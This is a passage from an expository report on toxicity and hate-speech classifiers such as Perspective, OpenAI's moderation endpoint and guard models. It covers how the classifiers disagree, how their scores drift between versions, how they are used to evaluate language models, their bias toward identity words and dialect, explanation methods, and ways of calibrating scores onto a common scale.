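Classifiers with similar test results can also disagree about individual texts. *HateBench* (2025) compares hate speech detectors on text written by language models, and the best two, TweetHate and OpenAI's endpoint, had F1 scores of 0.864 and 0.852. Two hypothetical detectors that each had a precision and recall of 0.86 on a collection with 100 hateful texts would each miss 14 hateful texts and wrongly flag 14 harmless ones. They could disagree on anywhere from 0 texts, if they made the same mistakes, to 56, if their mistakes never overlapped.

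### Seven systems on the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It tested seven systems on 958,500 hateful sentences built from a template. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. The systems were Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models.

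The average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The spread also differed greatly, with the middle half of scores spanning only 0.014 for Mistral's endpoint and 0.747 for OpenAI's. Mistral's scores are therefore of little use for identifying which of these sentences were worst.

A single correction for how strict each system is would not make their scores agree, as the results for two of the groups show. The sentences about each group were identical except for the group's name.

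| System | Average score, "woke people" | Average score, "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest scores in the table for "woke people" and the second highest for "Christians". A likely reason is that its definition of hate covers religion but not political outlook. Any correction that raised OpenAI's scores to Perspective's level for "woke people" would widen the gap between the two classifiers for "Christians".

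The OpenAI and Mistral endpoints also return a yes-or-no verdict, which Fasching and Lelkes used to infer each endpoint's threshold. OpenAI's appeared to be 0.40 and Mistral's 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5 on both.

Some of the widest gaps appeared in a separate set of positive sentences. For praise of white nationalists, Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99, Perspective averaged 0.263 and OpenAI's endpoint 0.02. Perspective averaged 0.596 on positive sentences about "stupid people", probably because of the word "stupid". Claude scored positive sentences that referred to Black people by a slur between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. People could also reasonably disagree about some of these cases. Whether praise for a hateful group is itself hateful depends on the definition, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately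 did not give the language models one.

The study probably overstates how much the systems would disagree if everyone used them as intended. It treats Perspective's toxicity score as a hate speech score, and it compares classifier confidences with numerical ratings from language models. It also uses sentences built from a template, which are unlike most of what people post, and newer models have replaced the language models it tested. But researchers and platforms often treat these different scores as interchangeable too, so the disagreement they face in practice may be just as large.

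### One classifier, several languages

A single classifier's scale can also change from one language to another. Perspective gives German text higher scores, but it scores abusive Hindi too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and others in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At any commonly used threshold, Perspective would flag the English word and miss the Hindi one. The gap may have narrowed since Jigsaw published a new multilingual design for Perspective in 2022.

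OpenAI's endpoint had a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model's AUPRC on a difficult multilingual test was 6.4 times the previous model's for Telugu and 5.6 times for Bengali. AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so the previous model's AUPRC for Telugu was below 0.16. A low toxicity score from that model was therefore weak evidence that a Telugu post was harmless.

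## What happens to comparisons when a classifier is updated or withdrawn?

When a classifier's makers retrain it, the same text may get a different score, so comparing a score from 2020 with one from 2023 can mean comparing two versions of the classifier. The best evidence of this comes from tests of language models, where researchers often copy results from earlier papers.

### How researchers grade a language model

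To test a language model for toxicity, researchers give it the beginnings of many texts, let it continue each one several times, and have a classifier score the continuations. They repeat each prompt because models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to both harmless and offensive continuations. *RealToxicityPrompts* set the usual procedure. It took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scored them.

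Three summaries of toxicity scores are common. The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score above a threshold, usually 0.5. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one such continuation. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8 |
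| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |

One of the eight continuations scores above 0.5, so the toxic fraction is 12.5%. One of the two prompts produced it, so the toxicity probability is 50%. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.6.

The last two summaries rise with the number of continuations, because each one is another chance of a high score. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, the small version of GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) sampled one continuation per prompt from the same model, and only about 4.2% scored above 0.5. Perspective had changed in between, but most of the gap comes from the number of continuations. If each continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, 48% of prompts would produce at least one toxic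 continuation in 25 attempts.

Even summary measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM, which uses five continuations per prompt, counted identical continuations only once but still divided by five. A model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times would therefore get a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt instead of 100%.

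### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much such results depend on when Perspective scored the text. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose published scores dated from before September 2020.

| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
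| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in the paper's table give 46%.

The largest changes in Perspective's scores look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These cases suggest that Perspective had become more accurate, but its old and new scores were no longer comparable.

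Part of the fall probably comes from how the sentences were selected. Few ordinary sentences score in the top quarter of Perspective's scale, so a collection of 25,000 that do will include many that Perspective has overrated. A classifier with different errors would give most of those a lower score, even if it didn't score text lower overall. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell for language-model text that nobody had selected by score.

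Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large changes. Jigsaw had warned that it could not notify users of every update, and users could not ask for an older version. Numbered versions once existed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares version 1 of the toxicity model with version 5, and shows that version 1 performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Retraining was the right response to that problem, but researchers couldn't tell which version had produced a given score.

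### A ranking that changed

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) released every continuation, partly so that others could check how the results depend on the classifier. This made it a good test of whether classifier updates affect conclusions. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations in April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, and 21 changed rank on that measure.

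OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved furthest, from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Its toxic fraction had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had such similar scores that this small change moved it past them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its toxic fraction stayed at 10.1%. Scores for models recently added to HELM did not change, which suggests that the changes came from updates to Perspective and not from random variation.

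The top of the ranking hardly changed. Models from Cohere, whose researchers wrote the study, stayed among the ten least toxic. The conclusion that some models were much less toxic than others therefore largely held, but the order of models with similar scores was unreliable.

Many papers that report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts kept the 2020 labels for the prompts but obtained new scores for the continuations. This makes models look less toxic than if Perspective had scored both at the same time. A likely reason is that the old "toxic" group contains thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which rarely lead to anything offensive.

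Suppose the highest-scoring continuations of three toxic prompts score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and those of two non-toxic prompts score 0.2 each. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.2. If the prompt whose continuation scored 0.3 moves to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.9 and 0.23, although no continuation has changed.

### Copying an old score

Researchers who propose a way to make language models less toxic often compare it with earlier methods by copying published figures, because running those methods again takes time. Suppose an old method had a toxic fraction of 10% in 2021, but a later version of Perspective would give 6% for the same continuations. If a new method gets 8% from the later version, a paper that copies the 10% will report an improvement. Rescoring the old continuations would show that the new method is worse. If the update had made Perspective stricter, a better method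 could look worse than the old one.

One example is UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's choice of words as it writes. Its paper took the results for rival methods from a 2021 paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations only months after a conference had accepted the UDDIA paper, and UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. But UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in its own paper. DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic than before.

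The update affected the methods differently, so researchers can't correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations with the date of scoring, and rescore everything they compare. If a result's continuations are unavailable, they would not treat it as safely comparable. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring all the earlier models if Perspective's scores for those texts change.

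Their own study covers only work whose continuations they could obtain, so it can't show how many published comparisons are wrong.

### When the classifier grades its own work

Scoring everything with one version of a classifier makes a comparison more consistent, but its errors can stay hidden if the same classifier filters the training text and scores the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which Perspective also labels datasets and benchmarks. A model can then do well on a test by learning Perspective's mistakes.

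The DAPT experiment in *RealToxicityPrompts* used Perspective both to select training text and to evaluate the result. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on the 2% of documents with the lowest Perspective scores, about 150,000 in all. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Much of this improvement is probably real, since documents with very low scores are unlikely to contain many insults. But Perspective's scores can't show how much of it came from avoiding harmless text that Perspective scores too high.

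Suppose a classifier detects insults but wrongly flags harmless text in one dialect and misses hatred expressed politely. A developer uses it to choose training text for a language model, then to score 1,000 continuations from before and after the training.

| Continuations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless remarks in the dialect | 20 | 2 |
| Polite hatred | 20 | 20 |
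| Flagged by the classifier | 60 | 7 |
| Toxic according to people | 60 | 25 |

Toxicity falls by 88% as measured by the classifier, while people would see a fall of 58%. The near disappearance of the dialect also counts as progress on the classifier's measure.

Hartmann and colleagues cite DExperts as another method trained on Perspective's scores. DExperts steers a language model with two others, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. In the version that Surana and colleagues tested, both were trained on Jigsaw's human-labelled news comments. Evaluating that version with Perspective is therefore less circular, because DExperts and Perspective share Jigsaw's idea of toxicity but not necessarily Perspective's individual errors.

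A shared blind spot can still distort the result. Surana and colleagues report that with DExperts, Perspective scored 100% of continuations below 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 98.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements without slurs or swearing. They interpret the difference as a weakness of DExperts. But Perspective often misses this kind of hatred, so the true share of harmless continuations may be well below 98.5%.

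Human labels can break the loop. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its researchers judged 100 texts written by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective 80% of the time, compared with 88% for documents from the web. Perspective therefore seems to have been less reliable on generated text, which is what it was being used to grade. Nobody knows how much the loop has inflated published results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers.

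### What remains after Perspective closes

After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, it will no longer be retrained without notice, but researchers will also be unable to correct comparisons by rescoring old texts. Where a paper copied old scores, it may never be clear which method was better.

Hartmann and colleagues preserved part of the record by sending the 6,162,826 texts in 77 public datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5,897,618, or 95.7%. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive records each text's scores for toxicity and five other attributes, and the time of the request. Almost a third of the texts are Jigsaw's news comments.

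Anyone can use the archive to run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, or to check Perspective for biases that nobody has looked for yet. Researchers can also study how Perspective changed. *RealToxicityPrompts* is among the 77 datasets, and the 2023 scores remain public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, so they can compare scores for the same prompts from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

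The archive only has scores for the texts in it, so researchers can't use it to grade the output of future language models. They also can't use it to rerun earlier versions of Perspective, so it can't settle a disputed result from 2021. Perspective doesn't provide a version number, so it's uncertain which version produced the archived scores. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those three months, the archive mixes scores from two versions, and the recorded times would be the only clue to which version produced each score.

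To respect privacy and the datasets' licences, the archive contains identifiers instead of texts. Users must fetch the texts from their original sources, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Only Jigsaw could fill the larger gaps, by releasing the old models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

### How current evaluations measure toxicity

Some researchers were still using Perspective in its last year. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts it "following prior work", and Surana and colleagues call it an industry standard. Neither paper gives a version or a scoring date where it describes the measurement. The researchers could not have known the version, but they could easily have added the date. garak, a program for testing language models, includes detectors that send text to Perspective, and these will stop working when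 the service closes.

*TriEval* (2026) uses a language-model rater instead of Perspective because Perspective can change between versions. This solves the problem only if the rater stays fixed. A downloaded model stays fixed, as long as researchers record which one they used, but a company can replace a model it offers online. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation endpoint is called "omni-moderation-latest" and that the model behind this name may change.

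OpenAI tests its own language models against its policies instead of a general definition of toxicity. In the system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI describes the raters as "LLM-based grading models", without naming a version. The score, called "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that do not break the relevant policy, so 0.98 means that 2% broke it. This isn't the rate in everyday use, because the test consists of deliberately difficult conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card.

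These tests change too, but the companies disclose at least some of the changes. With *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment, so a later "hate" score covers more than an earlier one. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in previous cards. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reports safety as a change from an earlier model and cautions that its improved tests make the results "not directly comparable" with those in previous cards.

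Readers can therefore compare models' scores within one card more safely than across cards. But OpenAI writes the policy, trains its models to follow it and chooses the raters that judge them, so if the training and the raters share a blind spot, the published scores won't show it.

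## Can outsiders find out why a text got its score?

Suppose a newspaper's comment system holds back a reader's comment because Perspective scored it 0.85. The reader might ask what data Perspective was trained on and who decided what counts as toxic. These questions concern transparency, and Jigsaw can answer them by disclosing its data, raters and model. The reader might also ask what in the comment produced the score, which concerns interpretability.

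Disclosure alone doesn't make a score interpretable. A company could publish every weight in a neural network, and still nobody could tell from those millions of numbers why one comment scored 0.85. A filter that blocks comments containing any word on a secret list is not transparent, but each decision is easy to understand if the filter highlights the word that triggered the block.

### What Jigsaw disclosed about Perspective

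Outsiders know a fair amount about the labelling, partly because Rieder and Skop reconstructed it from documentation, code and interviews. Jigsaw recruited raters through the company Crowdflower, tested them on comments with known answers, and gave them instructions with eight examples and a looser definition of toxicity than the published one. Jigsaw did not say who the raters were, and it kept some of the texts they rated private.

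Perspective also has attributes trained on 16 million comments from the New York Times, which are private too. The labels came from the tags moderators used when they rejected comments. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, recalled that most rejections fell under one tag, "inflammatory", and that the moderators would have used finer tags if they had known a model would learn from them.

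Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 80 to 90 English words), a limit missing from the published documentation. Most news comments are shorter, but a long comment that began politely and ended with an insult would get the score of its polite opening. Outsiders can discover such a limit by adding an insult to the end of longer and longer texts until the insult no longer changes the score. They can't discover the raters' ages or politics this way, and they couldn't tell which version of the model had produced a score.

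Other companies disclosed less. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and compared their documentation.

| Disclosed | Perspective | OpenAI | Google Natural Language | Amazon Comprehend | Microsoft Content Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Date of the model | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
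| Performance figures | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guidance on thresholds | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Caveats | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Google warned customers in the documentation for its Natural Language service that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". OpenAI has since replaced the model in this comparison.

Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw was relatively open. It published model cards, training collections and tests of its own models' biases, which critics built on. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 critique, and warn against taking the amount of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. The 2025 audit supports the warning. On Jigsaw's news comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts, while Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4%. Perspective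 had an advantage there because Jigsaw had released that collection, but it also had the lowest rate of wrongly flagged texts on ToxiGen, at 1.2%.

Companies have a reason to keep some things secret, since people who know how a filter works can evade it more easily. *Lost in Moderation* acknowledges this tension between secrecy and transparency, but offers Perspective as a counterexample. Perspective is only a partial counterexample, because Jigsaw kept much of its training data private.

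### Swearing, identity words and dialect

Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns unrelated to why people found the comments toxic. The simplest example is swearing, which caused many of Perspective's worst overestimates in the survey of 17,280 people. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

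Words for groups of people can have the same effect. Jigsaw's own researchers reported in 2018 that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. In the training data, the word "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. The researchers fixed this by adding Wikipedia articles that contained such words, assuming the articles were not toxic. Suppose 10% of all training texts are toxic, but 60 of the 100 that contain "gay" are. Adding 500 harmless texts with the word would lower the toxic share to 60 in 600, or 10%. The fix works only for words that someone thinks to include, and Jigsaw's list had 51 words.

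Researchers can test for this problem by changing one word in a sentence and comparing the scores. If "My neighbour is straight" scores 0.05 and "My neighbour is gay" scores 0.29, the change of word accounts for the difference of 0.24. *Lost in Moderation* applied this test to almost 35,000 pairs of sentences. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". All five services gave higher scores to sentences about LGBTQ+ people than to the same sentences about the majority group. Words for Latin Americans, by contrast, usually lowered the score slightly, so a classifier may also be too lenient towards hatred of some groups.

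Classifiers often miss hateful text that contains none of the usual hateful words. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, more than any other service in the audit. But it gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the texts it missed. Reliance on obvious words therefore explains only part of the failure.

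Dialect is harder to test, because a sentence in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, differs from its standard equivalent in more than one word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence from academic classifiers. In a 2019 study, Maarten Sap and others found that models trained on common hate speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five different collections. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also over-flags the dialect.

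Guard models can be just as dependent on single words. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested several on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. In many of the posts the slur was "reclaimed", meaning that members of the group it targets were using it with pride or affection. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile use as harmful. Its developers designed it for conversations with language models, not social media posts, but a platform that used it as a filter would have blocked every post with a reclaimed slur.

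### Why a disparity does not reveal its cause

Suppose an outsider shows that a classifier gives harmless posts in African American English higher scores than harmless posts in standard English. There are at least three possible causes:

- The raters may have been unfamiliar with the dialect and mistaken it for rudeness.
- The instructions may have told them to judge each comment alone, with no information about who was speaking to whom.
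- The training texts in the dialect may have contained an unusually large share of real insults, in which case the raters could have labelled every text correctly.

All three could produce the same scores, so outsiders can't tell them apart by querying the finished classifier, however many queries they make. They also need different fixes. New raters would help with the first problem but not the third, which needs more harmless texts in the dialect. Hartmann and colleagues therefore call Perspective's disparities "measurable but not explicable".

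Researchers with access to the labelling can separate the causes by experiment. In Sap's 2019 study, raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive. So the instructions, or the lack of context, caused part of the bias in that kind of data.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find posts hostile to Black people less offensive (r = −0.51). Conservative participants tended to find African American English more offensive. Fifteen posts is a small sample, but a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters also linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of anti-Black posts.

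Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. For posts hostile to Black people, the scores matched the ratings of participants with more racist beliefs better than those of other participants. This doesn't show that Jigsaw's raters held such beliefs. Perspective might have missed the hostility because the posts contained no obvious insults. One asked why there is no white history month. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a study by its own team that found that rater identity had a statistically significant effect on toxicity labels, so Jigsaw knew that raters' backgrounds matter. Outsiders can't test whether those backgrounds explain Perspective's errors without a description of the people who labelled its training data.

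The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including Google's, to share data with approved researchers. *Lost in Moderation* notes that this requirement does not cover Jigsaw, even though Google owns it.

### Marking the words behind a score

The most common kind of explanation highlights the words responsible for a score. In 2021, researchers including members of Jigsaw's team ran a competition called Toxic Spans Detection, in which programs had to find the parts of a post that made it toxic. Such programs could help moderators reading long comments. But they predict which words people would call toxic, and those may not be the words that affected Perspective's score.

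Shapley values, a method from game theory, come closer to explaining the score itself. The researcher hides different combinations of words, asks the classifier for a new score each time, and works out how much each word adds on average. Suppose only two words matter in "Only an idiot would trust this mayor", and the classifier returns these invented scores:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
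| Neither "idiot" nor "mayor" | 0.05 |
| "Mayor" only | 0.10 |
| "Idiot" only | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.78 |

"Idiot" adds 0.60 to the score when "mayor" is hidden and 0.68 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.09 for "mayor". The two values add up to 0.73, which is how much higher the full sentence scores than the version with both words hidden.

A 20-word comment has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so researchers estimate the values from a sample. Even so, *Lost in Moderation* needed more than a million queries, and the requests to Perspective took two weeks. The audit calculated values only for texts that the services had misclassified. The words "gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among those that contributed most to OpenAI's endpoint flagging harmless ToxiGen texts. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped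 hateful texts go unflagged.

Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors with the influential words highlighted and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms, against 15 to 27% for the other services, which suggests Jigsaw's repair had some effect. But the coders marked 9 to 18% of each service's errors "unsure", either because they could not tell whether the text was hateful or because they could not tell why the classifier had got it wrong. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

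Even perfect Shapley values would not fully explain the held-back comment's score. If "gay" added 0.24, the value would not show whether that weight came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts. It also wouldn't show whether the weight was justified. A high value for "idiot" may be justified in an insult to a mayor but not in "I felt like an idiot".

### Explanations written by language models

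Language models can give reasons for their classifications, but the wording of those reasons can depend on the prompt. Chance and Chang asked several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to decide whether each use of a slur was reclaimed or derogatory and to give a reason. When the prompt included definitions of both terms, the models' reasons repeated wording from the definitions, sometimes using words from one definition to justify the opposite label. For one slur, "reclamatory" became the most distinctive word in the reasons for calling a use derogatory. Without the definitions, the reasons referred more often to features of the post itself, such as emoji, hashtags and colloquial language.

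A reason that repeats the policy is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. The added definitions improved the verdicts of some models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3's worse.

A written policy at least gives users something to correct. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The change also lowered its scores for hostile uses, so it might let more real abuse through. They could not adjust WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 this way, and they conclude that the systems hardest to inspect are also the hardest to correct. Their set-up may partly explain the result for Llama Guard 3, since Hartmann and colleagues list Llama Guard among the models that accept a user's policy.

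Most people whose comments are flagged by a classifier see neither a policy nor a reason. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zangl, which found that toxicity detection tools on civic platforms often lacked a clear mechanism for explaining decisions.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues draw ten requirements from Perspective's failures and divide them into technical and governance requirements. The ten can also be grouped by purpose.

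| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Measuring something definite | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying; define toxicity together with affected communities; make the score reflect how far people agree; take account of speaker, target and earlier conversation; test each language separately |
| Letting outsiders check it | Give every version a citable label; open the model, training data and labelling scheme, including rater demographics; have independent auditors test it continuously and publish the repairs |
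| Keeping it independent and available | Separate it from vendors and from the systems it evaluates; spread the funding over several institutions |

They judge that no available classifier both has citable versions and states clearly what it measures. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. But it is more open, since anyone can keep a copy of the model and study the competition data it was trained on. OpenAI's endpoint, they argue, has neither citable versions nor a clear statement of what it measures, because the model behind its name can change and its categories are fixed. The second criticism seems harsh, as OpenAI publishes definitions of those categories.

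Guard models can arguably take some account of context, because users can supply a policy that defines what to detect. But a policy that permits reclaimed slurs doesn't identify the speaker. Whoever writes the policy also chooses the definition, and people rarely keep a record of the policy's versions.

The requirement to use context may help less than expected. Research that Jigsaw lists found that seeing the previous comment changed some raters' verdicts, but classifiers did not seem to improve when given the same information. *Lost in Moderation* cites other work in which information about the sender or the conversation did help.

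Nobody has built a classifier that meets all ten requirements, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what one would cost. They point to working examples of some parts. EleutherAI, a research group, numbers the versions of every task in its widely used evaluation software, and the non-profit MLCommons took over the testing platform Dynabench from Meta in 2022. Privacy is a harder problem. Outsiders need to know who the raters were to explain why a classifier over-flags a dialect, and the classifier needs information about who is speaking to judge a reclaimed slur. Both require more personal data about people who are often already targets of abuse.

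## Can scores from different classifiers be put on one scale?

Researchers can compare two classifiers without knowing how either one works. They can run both on the same texts, ask people to label those texts, and see how often people call a text toxic at each score from each classifier. The human labels then serve as the common scale. Other methods try to use fewer labels, or replace the yes-or-no label with a finer one.

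### Calibrating on a shared sample

Suppose a news site has people label a random sample of its comments, then scores the same comments with classifiers A and B. A scores 200 comments at about 0.7, and people call 40 of them toxic. B scores 150 comments at about 0.4, and people call 30 of them toxic. On this site, 0.7 from A and 0.4 from B both mean a 20% chance that a comment is toxic. The site can build a conversion table by repeating this at other scores and fitting a curve for each classifier as Vidgen and colleagues did.

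| Chance that people call the comment toxic | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

B's score is 0.3 below A's in the first two rows but only 0.1 below it in the third, so adding a fixed amount to B's scores would not turn them into A's.

After the conversion, the average of either classifier's probabilities matches the share of toxic comments on the site. The two classifiers may still give the same comment different probabilities, such as 20% from A and 5% from B. Their probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for some groups of comments. If A scores harmless comments in one dialect too high, its converted probabilities will remain too high for that dialect and will be too low for other comments.

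A shared sample can also link two versions of the same classifier. Wu and Resnick had crowd workers label 3,460 comments on news stories, posted in August 2021 and split about evenly between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. In May 2022 they noticed that Perspective had begun to give many comments much lower scores. They used the same labelled comments to fit new curves for the new version, and found that any given score meant a higher chance of toxicity than it had in the old version. Averaging the raw scores would have made toxicity appear to fall on all three platforms that month.

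### Why a curve may not carry over

Wu and Resnick fitted a separate curve for each platform. A score of 0.5 meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

This can happen even if people's judgements and the classifier stay the same. Suppose A gives 0.7 to both insults and swearing, and people call half of the insults but only 5% of the swearing toxic. On the news site, a third of the comments with this score are insults, so 20% are toxic. On a gaming forum, only a ninth are insults, so 10% are toxic. If B ignores swearing, 20% of the comments it scores 0.4 may still be toxic on the forum. A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 would then match on the news site but not on the forum.

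The mix of texts also differs between countries. In *HateDay* (2024), a collection of 240,000 labelled tweets from a single day, the amount and kinds of hate speech varied considerably across eight languages and four countries. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites evidence that calibration commonly gets worse when the data change. Labelling a new sample for each platform and period is safest, but researchers hoped to avoid that expense by using a classifier.

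### Making every classifier flag the same share

Another method, which needs no labels, is to set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of texts, such as the highest-scoring 10%. This removes differences in strictness, which can be large. Yue and Vance ran Detoxify and another classifier, IMSYPP, on their 1.25 million news comments. At its usual setting, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of them, while IMSYPP flagged 37.3%.

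They then tested whether articles with more comments have a larger share of toxic comments. With each doubling of the number of comments, the toxic share rose by 0.15 percentage points according to Detoxify and 1.58 points according to IMSYPP. Human raters called 7.6% of comments toxic. When both classifiers were set to flag that same share, the rise was 0.32 points with Detoxify and 0.34 with IMSYPP, compared with 0.32 using the human labels.

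The same thresholds did not work for a closely related question, whether longer reply threads are more toxic. For each doubling of thread length, toxicity rose by 0.22 points according to Detoxify, fell by 0.20 according to IMSYPP, and rose by 0.15 according to the human labels. Equal flag rates do not remove such biases, because two classifiers can flag the same number of comments but choose different ones.

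A more basic problem is that fixing the share of comments a classifier flags can't show how common toxicity is. Suppose 5% of comments on one forum and 15% on another are toxic. A researcher who makes the classifier flag 10% of each will conclude that the forums are equally toxic. A single threshold that flags 10% of all the comments combined avoids this, since the classifier might then flag 6% on the first forum and 14% on the second. But the researcher still chose the overall figure of 10%, and it would be the same if toxicity doubled on both forums.

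### Correcting the count for errors

Researchers often estimate prevalence by counting the flagged texts. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that this method is biased under some kinds of change in the data. A standard correction uses two figures from a labelled sample: the recall r and the false positive rate f, which is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. If p is the prevalence, then

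flag rate = r × p + f × (1 − p), and therefore p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose 5% of the comments on a forum are toxic.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 8.75% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 1% | 3.95% | 5% |

The raw counts differ by a factor of more than two, but the corrected estimates agree. The correction depends on both error rates staying the same. If another forum also has 5% toxic comments but A flags 7% of its harmless ones, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 7.5%.

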